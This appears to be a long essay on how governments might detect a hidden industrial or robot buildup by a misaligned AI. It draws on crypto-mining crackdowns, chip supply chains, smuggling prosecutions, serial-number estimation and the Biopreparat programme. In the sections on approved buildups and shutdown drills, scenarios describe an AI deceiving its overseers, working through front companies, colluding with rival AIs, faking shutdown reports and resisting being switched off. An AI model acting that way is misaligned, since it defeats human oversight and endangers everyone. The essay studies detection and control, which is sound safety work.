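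Some bitcoin miners in China seem to have kept working in hiding after the authorities began closing mines in the spring of 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimated China's share of the world's bitcoin mining at more than 40% that spring. The estimate fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to about 22% in September. It was still 21% in January 2022, well after the government had declared a nationwide ban.

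Bitcoin miners worldwide were drawing about ten gigawatts, so a fifth of the total suggests about two gigawatts inside China, as much as 200 data centres of 10 megawatts each. Miners couldn't have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. Cambridge's researchers thought it more likely that many had kept working and disguised their locations until they felt safer. An official who trusted the August figure would have believed the ban had succeeded completely.

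The estimate is uncertain because it came from internet addresses. Several mining pools, which miners join to share their earnings, gave Cambridge data on where their members seemed to be, but miners inside or outside China could disguise their location. The method also depends on miners contacting a pool to get paid. A hidden AI cluster would not need to do this, and could do much of its work without any outside connection.

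Malaysia's national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, had a direct financial reason to look for illegal cryptocurrency mining. The government said in 2025 that the company had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) to it since 2020, and that investigators had identified some 13,800 premises. That is about 330,000 ringgit per site. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, a typical site that stole power for a year would have drawn about 75 kilowatts. Investigators therefore found thousands of sites close to the smallest size in Koopmanschap and Barten's table, and satellites could hardly have distinguished sites that small from shops.

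The investigators could look for stolen electricity, which a search for AI data centres might not be able to do. When miners bypass a meter, more electricity flows through the local transformer than customers pay for. The utility can measure the difference and send people to the right street. Police have used drones with thermal cameras to narrow the search further, and miners have responded by using heat shields and moving between empty shops. The losses still built up over more than five years, and nobody knows how many sites the investigators missed.

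An AI with money would have no reason to steal electricity. If a front company paid its bills, the power measured at the transformer would match the total on customers' meters, so comparing the two would not expose it. The utility would have to check whether the customer's business was real, for example by asking why a supposed cold store had no refrigerated trucks. It has little reason to do that when the customer pays on time.

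## Tracking equipment, components, money and people

A front company's equipment purchases leave records with sellers, shippers and banks, even though its electricity use may not interest the utility as long as it pays on time. The easiest inputs to track are **chokepoints**, which only a few suppliers make, because a warning agency can get most of the world's sales records from those suppliers.

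### Advanced chips and the machines that make them

AI chip production has some of the narrowest chokepoints in industry, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins processors to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory.

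An agency with these companies' records could check them against one another. Nvidia's B200 chip carries eight stacks of memory. If the memory makers shipped eight million stacks for the B200 in a year, Nvidia could have made at most a million of the chips. If Nvidia reported only 900,000, the leftover memory would be enough for another 100,000. The spare stacks might be in storage, scrapped, or in undeclared chips.

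Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. But companies can still get chip-making equipment past export controls. Fortune (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department fined Applied Materials $252 million in February for illegally shipping equipment worth $126 million to China through a Korean subsidiary.

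### Parts for robots

Robot parts are a mixed group. Some come from very few suppliers, but most also go into other products.

| Input | How concentrated supply is | Who holds the records | Other large uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision reducers and the actuators built around them | High: Japan's Nabtesco claims about 60% of the market for larger robot joints | Reducer makers and robot makers | Industrial robots |
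| Planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push | High: a few mainly European specialists, with Chinese firms entering | Screw makers | Aircraft and machine tools |
| Rare-earth magnets | Very high by country: China makes about 90% | Magnet makers and China's export licensing office | Electric cars and wind turbines |
| Battery cells | High by country: China makes more than three-quarters | Cell makers and customs | Electric cars |
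| Machine tools | Low, although a few firms supply most of the electronic controllers | Toolmakers, controller makers and service engineers | Almost all manufacturing |

Batteries would be a poor indicator of robot production. A humanoid robot needs about two kilowatt-hours of battery and an electric car about 60, so a million robots would need the same battery capacity as about 33,000 cars, which is fewer than the world buys in a day. Reducers and roller screws would be better indicators because robots would account for a much larger share of the demand for them.

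Magnet records exist, but they may be in the wrong country. China began requiring export licences for some rare-earth magnets in April 2025. Elon Musk told investors that month that the rule had affected Tesla's humanoid robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not have a military use. A warning system would need the same information about how magnets will be used, but an agency in Washington or London would not automatically receive it from China.

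Many companies make machine tools, but the tools are unusually easy to trace after the sale. Some Japanese manufacturers fit a sensor that locks the machine if anyone moves it, and the owner has to contact the manufacturer to unlock it.

All these records are most useful early in a buildup. A robot factory that kept expanding would probably start making its own screws and reducers, so its orders to outside suppliers could fall while its output rose. An analyst would then have to track raw materials such as steel, copper and rare earths, which have far more uses than these parts.

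### How many chips have a known owner

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%, to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (who call the units chips). Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners, so somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

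Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, when its ownership data end, up from 63% in early 2024. An agency could therefore cover most of this capacity by getting regular figures from five companies.

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its revenue from AI computing among chip types and using the price of each type. That revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the 2023 fiscal year to $102.3 billion two years later, doubling about every seven and a half months. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The chips may not start running until months later, possibly in someone else's data center.

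Accounting mistakes can be as large as what an agency is looking for. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had inflated the "Other" category by around a million H100-equivalents, about as many as the Abilene site holds.

Companies often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch AI lists those chips under the cloud companies' names. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes separate estimates, published in September, of how much computing power five leading developers use. A misaligned AI that rented chips through a front company would not appear in either dataset. The best evidence would be in the cloud company's customer records, where the front company would look like an ordinary customer.

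### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the number smuggled there gives some idea of how much gets past a powerful government's controls on a supply chain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers got about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, enough to fill five of the eight buildings at Abilene.

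Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. The first started with public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Partly by analogy with tax evasion, Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The second estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by how much each might sell. The medians of the two estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

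CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. Epoch AI based its dealer calculation on the CNAS model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may not all have gone to China, and Epoch AI treats the case as very uncertain, but anyone who compared the two figures could see a gap that needed explaining.

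In the larger case, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that people linked to the server maker Super Micro had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

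Prosecutors say the plotters filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to fool auditors, and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. The manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Switching on a few of them might have exposed the fraud.

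AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that one defendant, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges in March 2026, 29 months later. An industry that doubled every 12 months would have grown more than fivefold in that time.

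Smaller cases involved simpler disguises. In Tampa, prosecutors say the buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal. In Houston, they say workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a network that moved at least $160 million of chips. Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026) reports an alleged $300 million scheme that sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

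The government has started to close these routes. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports on a new export rule from November. According to EconoTimes, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. That exemption works only if officials know who owns or controls the buyer. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had obtained Nvidia chips, and that some had leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

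### Chips that report their location

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method that could help to verify a chip's location. Servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, so a smuggler who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

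The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check where exported chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

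*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March would give officials up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The bill would also let them choose periodic audits instead of location signals. The requirement covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would reveal nothing about a buildup inside the United States. Even a perfect location signal would only confirm that an approved company's chips were in that company's building, not what they were being used for.

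### Estimating output from a few serial numbers

If a manufacturer numbers its products in order, analysts can estimate how many it has made from a small sample. Suppose an agency examines five robots of the same model, and the highest serial number is 200. The factory has made at least 200, and probably more, because the sample is unlikely to include the very last one. The standard estimate adds roughly the average gap between the observed numbers:

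N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Here m is the highest serial number and k is the number of robots in the sample. With m = 200 and k = 5,

N = 200 × 1.2 − 1 = 239

A sample of five robots leaves a lot of uncertainty, and a 95% interval runs from 200 to about 364. If the agency had examined 20 robots and the highest number had still been 200, the upper end would fall to about 232.

Allied analysts used serial numbers to estimate German production during the Second World War. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) explains that earlier Allied estimates relied on pre-war data, assumptions about what German units needed, and contradictory secret reports. In early 1943, a section of the American embassy in London began studying markings on captured equipment. It started with about 2,000 tyres from crashed aircraft and supply dumps in North Africa. Manufacturers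 had stamped each tyre with a serial number and a two-letter date code, and some of the codes were easy to break. Fulda, for example, used the letters of "Fulda Münster" for the 12 months.

The analysts then collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, mostly from captured logbooks, repair records and parts catalogues. After the war, Ruggles and Brodie could compare the resulting estimates of monthly tank production with German records.

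| Month | Tanks made, from German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The conventional estimates were between four and eight times too high. The serial-number estimates were much better, with errors of 39%, 10% and 4%, but they were less reliable for estimating growth. Between the first and last rows, German output doubled about every 17 months, whereas the serial-number estimates imply 27 months and the conventional ones 41. An analyst needs both the total and the doubling time to calculate warning time, and a moderate error in one early month can badly distort the doubling time.

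The tank numbers also had gaps, because German authorities gave each manufacturer bands of numbers and started each new model at a round hundred. Anyone who applied the formula without noticing the gaps would have overestimated the number of tanks.

Components can also show how much equipment a country is producing. The road wheels on German tanks carried the number of the mould that made them. Analysts used the wheels from just two tanks to estimate how many moulds were in use, and British wheel makers told them how many wheels a mould could produce. From this, they estimated that Germany built 270 tanks in February 1944. German records show that it built 276.

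The same reasoning works with purchase records. If a robot needs 28 actuators and a factory has bought 1.4 million, it has enough for 50,000 robots. If the factory has declared only 20,000 robots, an inspector could ask to see the spare actuators.

A hostile AI could defeat the serial-number method by numbering its robots at random or not at all. Regulators could require consecutive numbers on all robots sold, but that rule would not cover robots that never left the factory. Analysts would also struggle to get a fair sample. The Germans left tanks on battlefields, but while a buildup was still peaceful, analysts could examine only the robots its owners chose to sell.

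### Accounts, ownership registers and bank reports

Company accounts are useful when the company is large, public and honest. US listed companies report every quarter, but most private American companies don't have to publish accounts. A private British company usually has nine months after the end of its financial year to file, so a factory it bought on the first day of that year might not appear in public accounts for 21 months. If the business doubled in size every 12 months, it would have more than tripled by then.

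A **beneficial-ownership register** lists the people who ultimately own or control a company, even if they do so through other companies. Britain's register generally lists anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, so five partners with 20% each might not appear. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from its ownership-reporting rule.

Even a complete register of company owners could miss a misaligned AI. If the AI persuaded a real entrepreneur to start a robotics company, the register would correctly list the entrepreneur. The AI would own no shares and might only write the business plan and choose the suppliers.

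Banks see a company's payments much sooner than registrars see its accounts. American banks, casinos, money transmitters and securities firms must report suspicious activity, normally within 30 days of detecting it. They filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year, so a report may not lead to an investigation. A bank also has little reason to file one when an established manufacturer pays for machine tools. An extra billion dollars spent on data centres might not look odd either, because technology companies already spend hundreds of billions a year on them.

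Financial records are better at exposing contradictions. In 2013 Howard Wilkinson, a manager at Danske Bank's Estonian branch, noticed that a British partnership was moving large sums through the branch even though it had told Britain's company registry that it was dormant. Each record had looked acceptable to the institution that held it until he compared the two. Wilkinson reported the discrepancy to the bank that December, but Danske did not publish the full scale of the suspect foreign money passing through the branch, about €200 billion of payments over nine years, until September 2018.

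### Workers and whistleblowers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective and notes their strong precedent. A worker can explain what a building is for, which is often impossible to tell from satellite images.

A sale of Japanese machine tools shows how valuable such a person can be, and how late the warning can come. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The export papers described simpler machines. In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal, reported the sale to the committee that coordinated Western export controls. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They confirmed the sale only in 1987, more than four years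 after the first deliveries.

The chance of a tip depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each worker who understands a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one reports it within a year is 95% with 300 such workers, 26% with 30 and 3% with three. Real workers influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but replacing 99% of the staff with robots would remove most of this source of warning. That loss would come just as the factory became more capable of running without people.

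Outsiders would still see parts of the operation. Builders pour foundations, drivers make deliveries, and the toolmaker's engineers install and repair machines. But each sees only a little, and may see nothing wrong. One of them might learn that a factory has ordered far more reducers than it needs, but not know whether the reason is fraud, poor planning or preparation for a new product.

Existing reward schemes would give people such as service engineers little reason to speak up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in large cases, so it pays nothing unless someone has broken the law and paid a penalty. A service engineer who reported a lawful but puzzling factory would get nothing and might lose a customer. An agency that wanted such reports would have to pay for useful information whether or not it led to a conviction, and protect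 the engineer even if the factory proved harmless.

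## Telling a hostile buildup from growth that people have approved

A service engineer might notice that a factory has more reducers than it needs, but a hostile buildup might not contain anything odd. If investors wanted the factory, officials licensed it and the machines do what the paperwork describes, an agency could have complete records of the site and still get no warning.

### Three buildups that people approve

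In the scenario Shulman described to Patel, rival governments authorise robot industries while AI systems that have already subverted their controls wait for construction to finish. Shulman thinks a government with a lead of a year or two might put off building dangerous robot armies, then give in when its rivals catch up. The AI systems leave flaws in all the new machines they design. Building a formal army hardly makes a difference, because AI operates the factories and robots anyway.

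*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story as a dated forecast with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American AI called Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is developing terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and officials waive the usual rules, and investors contribute trillions of dollars. The zones produce some consumer goods and some weapons, but mostly more factories, and by the end of 2028 they are making a million robots a month. The two countries then agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, which is also misaligned. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

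The plotter in Forethought's story is a human, the chief executive whose robots make drones when the government tries to break up the company. The chief executive may not have considered a coup until the government threatened the company. In that case, there was no plot before the threat, and investigators would not have found one even if they had read every email.

Applied to a misaligned AI, the three stories rest on much the same argument:

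1. People will want industries that AI runs, and will approve them.
2. The AI in charge is misaligned, and the people who could stop it don't know or don't believe it.
3. Until it is ready, it runs the factories just as a loyal AI would.
4. It can turn the factories and robots into armed force faster than people can respond.
5. By then, nobody can switch them off.

If all five premises are true, people can watch the whole buildup and learn nothing from it about the AI's intentions.

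### Which premises are speculative

People already approve AI-related construction on an enormous scale, so they would probably approve more. The million robots a month in *AI 2027* is more speculative. Counterpoint Research's figure of 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 works out at about 3,700 a month. Humanoid output would have to grow 270-fold to reach a million a month, which means doubling about every four months until the end of 2028. The comparison is a little unfair because *AI 2027* counts robots of many kinds, but the scenario also depends on superintelligent AI to design the robots and manage the factories.

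AI 2027 acknowledges that its scenario involves guesswork. It says AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story, and it compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting a much better player's chess moves. It also says there is no consensus about what goals an advanced AI would develop, so the hidden misalignment is speculative too.

Even in this story, people find signs of the misalignment. In late 2027, before the zones or any robot factories exist, researchers testing the AI collect circumstantial evidence that Agent-5's predecessor is working against them. Somebody leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the AI.

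The AI might also be less patient than the argument supposes. Shulman gives reasons for it to act early: a newer generation of AI might replace it, rival AIs might move first, or somebody might discover it while it waits. In *AI 2027*, the joint successor waits unusually long because it cares so much about succeeding, and people trust it more with every quiet week. Those weeks should increase their trust little, if at all, because a hostile AI that was waiting would also have a clean record.

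There is evidence about how fast factories can switch to making weapons. A government could also test whether people can still shut down a site.

### How much growth people have approved

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, spending doubles about every 14 months, the same doubling time Binder calculated for a fully automated economy on wartime hours. The match is a coincidence, but an agency that treated such fast growth as suspicious would flag these four well-known companies.

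The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in all of 2026. In October, Meta raised the low end of its forecast by $5 billion, and Microsoft lowered its own by $5 billion because suppliers delivered late. Nobody would open an investigation over a change of this size, but $5 billion would buy 50,000 robots at $100,000 each.

Commitments are even harder to use as a baseline. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's total for future spending by these four companies and Oracle, made up of $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders. The companies report their figures differently, and some of the money is unrelated to data centres. Some leases run for 30 years, so the total combines servers due next month with rent due in the 2050s. Alphabet's share grew nearly eightfold in a year, doubling about every four months.

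Electricity use changes more slowly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use 950 in 2030, an average increase of 93 terawatt-hours a year. The whole world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for 1.7%. A hostile one-gigawatt site running nonstop would use about nine terawatt-hours a year, less than a tenth of the expected annual increase. The local grid operator would certainly know about such a large customer, but nobody could infer the site's existence from the world total.

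A slow-growing total can hide fast growth in one part. The IEA also tracks the most advanced AI data centres by satellite, and their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled in less than a year.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial sites and one of them is hostile. An agency has a test that flags a hostile site 95% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 2% of the time. This sounds like a good test, but 2% of 9,999 harmless sites is about 200 false alarms. The chance that a flagged site is hostile is

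0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 200) = 0.5%

A second test that is just as good would clear all but four of the 200 harmless sites. If the second test's errors have nothing to do with the first test's, the chances after each flag are:

| Flags | Harmless sites with that many flags | Chance that the hostile site has them | Chance that a site with them is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 9,999 | – | 0.01% |
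| One | 200 | 95% | 0.5% |
| Two | 4 | 90% | 18% |
| Three | 0.08 | 86% | 91% |

An 18% chance may not justify bombing a factory, but it would justify inspecting it. The second test also saves a lot of work. If each inspection takes a team two weeks, five teams would need about 80 weeks to inspect every site with one flag, but only two weeks to inspect the five or so sites with two flags.

Tests with independent errors are hard to find. A site's high power use and large cooling system both result from having many computers, so together they are little more than one piece of evidence. Suppose half of the 200 harmless sites also fail the second test, because they are all new, fast-growing and highly automated. Then 100 harmless sites would have two flags, and fewer than 1% of the sites with two flags would be hostile.

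The 95% is also the least reliable number in the example. An agency can measure how often its test flags ordinary factories, but it can't measure how often the test catches AI buildups, because it has no confirmed ones to try it on. It could ask a team to play a hostile AI and disguise a site, but the team might be much worse at this than a real hostile AI. If hostile sites look exactly like harmless ones, the test will flag 2% of both. A flagged site then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile, the same chance the agency gave it before the test.

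The example doesn't work in Shulman's scenario because it assumes that one site differs from the rest. If the same subverted AI runs all 10,000 sites, comparing them won't reveal anything. They might all look normal because the baseline for comparison already includes the buildup.

### Indicators that might separate the two

An agency could look for gaps between what a site declares and what it uses. If a factory declares 50 megawatts and draws 90, someone should be able to explain the other 40, and the agency can ask about it without guessing at anyone's motives.

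Many gaps have innocent causes. The IEA notes that data centres often start with a larger grid connection than they need and add servers gradually. Those that generate their own power from gas need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than their demand, so a 500-megawatt site might have 650 to 850 megawatts of generators. The load on an AI data centre can also swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. A single reading is therefore almost useless, and an agency would need the total over weeks or months. That total may be hard to get, because open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

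Tracking materials has the same problem. If a robot maker buys 100,000 tonnes of metal a year and can't account for 1% of it, the missing 1,000 tonnes might have been scrapped or miscounted, but it would also be enough for 12,500 robots weighing 80 kilograms each.

A gap could expose a secret workshop inside an approved zone. But that would not help in the three scenarios above, where people have approved all the electricity and metal the AI uses, so it doesn't need to hide any.

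A high **share of output that goes into more capacity** is weak evidence of a hostile buildup. In *AI 2027*, the share is more than half. An AI that wanted the largest possible force later would have a reason to build factories first, but so does any company in a growing market. Stanciuc reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into spending more on operations and equipment than they take in. Poor returns wouldn't reveal a hostile buildup either, since the research firm Gartner has warned that much of this spending may never pay off. The share is more useful for estimating warning time, because an automated economy doubles faster if people consume less of its output.

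**Falling need for human labour** might not show up in the number of employees. In *AI 2027*, workers who have lost their jobs move to the zones for the high pay, and Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct every detail of their construction work. Employment would rise while the workers made fewer of the decisions.

It would be better to measure how much the site can do without its staff, which public holidays and strikes naturally test. If a factory's output falls by 60% over a holiday one year and by 10% two years later, it has become much less dependent on its staff. The owners probably paid for that change, so it is weak evidence of hostile intent, but it does suggest that a walkout would no longer stop the factory.

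An agency can also find out **who is able to shut a site down** and make them prove it in a drill. People have to physically cut the power and watch the machines stop, because a compromised AI could report a shutdown that never happened. Some owners will have good reasons to object. In an aluminium smelter, for example, the metal starts to solidify if the power stays off for several hours, and repairs can take months. An AI could raise a similar objection about its own factories, so the agency would have to test one production line at a time or pay for the lost output.

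Shutdown drills may not expose a hostile AI, because it might cooperate with every drill until it was strong enough to refuse. A working off switch is still useful because it can deter an open coup. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 considers a coup in December 2027 but decides against it because people could probably still shut it down. It spends the next two years encouraging people to build an economy in which they can no longer do so.

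Gaps in a site's declared energy or materials can reveal concealment. The site's levels of reinvestment and automation, and its results in shutdown drills, mostly indicate how dangerous it would be if its AI were hostile.

### How fast factories switched to weapons, 1940 to 1943

**Convertible capacity** is civilian production that its controller could switch to weapons, rated by how long the switch would take. Some of the best evidence on switching times comes from American carmakers. They began taking large weapons contracts in 1940, and the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942.

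| Company | What it started with | Weapon | Time to the first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac | A working car plant, and a tank design that used its own engines | M5 light tank | About 8 weeks after its last car |
| Chrysler | Farmland, and a tank design that the army was still changing | M3 medium tank | About 8 months after the contract |
| Ford | Farmland, and another company's bomber design | B-24 bomber | About 17 months after construction began |

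Chrysler built its first tank, and Ford its first bomber, long before either company reached mass production. Chrysler took more than two years from its contract to reach about 900 tanks a month, and Ford took about three years to reach its target of a bomber an hour.

Cadillac's eight weeks don't include all the preparation, because its engineers had put Cadillac engines into a test tank the year before, while the factory was still making cars. An AI could do similar design work for every plant it ran without doing anything a satellite could photograph. *AI 2027* uses the wartime conversion as its model and expects a superintelligent AI to manage a faster one. That seems reasonable for some of the delays, such as those Ford had in redrawing the bomber's plans for mass production and in finding, training and housing workers. Even with better planning, the AI would still need to make and install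 new machine tools.

An agency shouldn't rely on owners to estimate their own conversion times. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using spare capacity in the car industry to build 500 aircraft a day. Carmakers, who were selling a lot of cars at the time, replied that few of their machines were suitable. Once they had to stop, they found war work for many of the machines.

Conversion times are most useful when compared with the time defenders need. If officials would need six months to notice a conversion and stop it, they should count any plant that could convert faster than that as part of the AI's potential force, even if it makes only refrigerators. That would include Cadillac's plant but not a site like Ford's farmland.

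General-purpose robots would have the shortest conversion times. For some tasks, switching to military work might take no longer than a software update, since a robot that can carry boxes through a warehouse can probably carry ammunition, and one that can assemble phones can probably assemble small drones.

The wartime conversion of American car factories was easy to see, because output of passenger cars fell from nearly 3.8 million in 1941 to 139 in 1943. A factory that used as much power and steel as before but delivered far fewer goods would be a strong sign of conversion. However, the chief executive in Forethought's scenario needs only enough tiny drones to neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. A company with a huge industrial base might make those without missing a delivery.

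### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme inside a civilian organisation for about 15 years. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972, and two years later it founded Biopreparat, officially part of the civilian microbiology industry. Biopreparat made real vaccines and medicines, but it also developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons.

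Estimates of the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme vary, partly because the army had its own laboratories. Biopreparat had some 30,000 to 40,000 staff at dozens of sites. Shulman gave Patel a figure of about 50,000 for the Soviet programme.

One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, shows how a government can keep convertible capacity in reserve. The plant stood beside a factory that made pesticides and other ordinary products. Ken Alibek, who once ran the plant, said it could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in about ten months if war seemed likely. It never got the order to start full production. An inspector looking for a stockpile there would not have found one, although the fermentation tanks were in place.

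For years, Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of running a biological weapons programme but lacked good evidence. In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people downwind of an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to explain, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

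If Biopreparat had 30,000 staff throughout those 15 years, it produced one defector of Pasechnik's importance in 450,000 person-years of work. The real number of person-years is lower because the organisation grew over time, and many of the staff did not know its full purpose. They also lived in a police state that rarely let them travel. Even so, a 1% annual chance that each insider will speak up looks much too high for a secret state programme.

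An approved AI buildup could be harder to expose than Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program. Biopreparat's leaders knew what it was for, so one of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, could defect and reveal it. If an AI has deceived everyone at a company, nobody there knows the real purpose of the buildup. The managers would believe that the robots were for building houses, so even a lie detector test would not expose the plan.

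### Limiting capacity whatever its purpose

If nobody can judge the purpose of a buildup, a government could limit its size instead. For example, it could bar any AI from controlling more than a certain number of robots, whatever their use. An agency would have to count robots, which is difficult but much easier than determining an AI's intentions. It could enforce the limit without proving that the owners were lying or the AI was misaligned.

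The limit has to be well below M, the capacity at which resistance fails. If M is a million robots and the limit is 50,000, an AI that exceeds the limit still has to double its force 4.3 times to reach M. An agency that counted only half the robots would detect the breach one doubling late, with 3.3 doublings left.

The limit also has to apply before a company is strong enough to resist it. In Forethought's story, the attempt to break up the company sets off the coup. Forethought recommends strict government oversight of weapons development once AI becomes good enough at it. That oversight would catch a company that spent years designing weapons, but the company in the story might not start designing them until it needed them.

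The obvious objection to limiting growth is that people want it. If 9,999 sites in 10,000 are harmless, a limit on all of them mostly restrains harmless ones. If an industry stopped at its limit when it could have kept doubling every year, after three years it would be making an eighth of what it could have made. Some of the missing output would have been houses, medical equipment and power stations. Even in the race ending of *AI 2027*, people get cures for most diseases and an end to poverty before the AI kills them. With a loyal AI, they could have kept both.

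Supporters of a limit can reply that a delay is better than a takeover, because people can build the houses later. This argument is good only if the limit is temporary, so a government would have to say what would persuade it to raise the limit, such as a reliable way to check an AI's goals. If it couldn't name anything, the limit would in effect be permanent.

A limit would also be hard for one country to keep alone. In *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the American company's leaders ask, "Why stop when we are winning?" Shulman's argument about rival powers leads to the same difficulty. Each would fear becoming helpless if the other cheated, so they would need some way to check each other's robots and factories.

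Limiting each AI model separately might allow more of the growth. If M is a million robots and each model can run at most 50,000, 40 models could run two million robots in total, and no single model could win a war. But this works only if the models don't cooperate, because together they would have a force twice as large as M. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal against people, and in Shulman's scenario all the AI systems are already working together.

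A government could instead limit only the industrial capacity that can be converted quickly to military use. General-purpose robots and drone factories would count fully toward the limit, while cement kilns, farms and housing would count for little or nothing. People would keep much of the growth they wanted, and defenders would have time to react if an AI began converting the slower kinds of capacity. The government would need to revise these weights often, because a plant that takes a year to retool with human workers might take a few weeks once robots can do the work.

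## What arms-control inspection offers as a model

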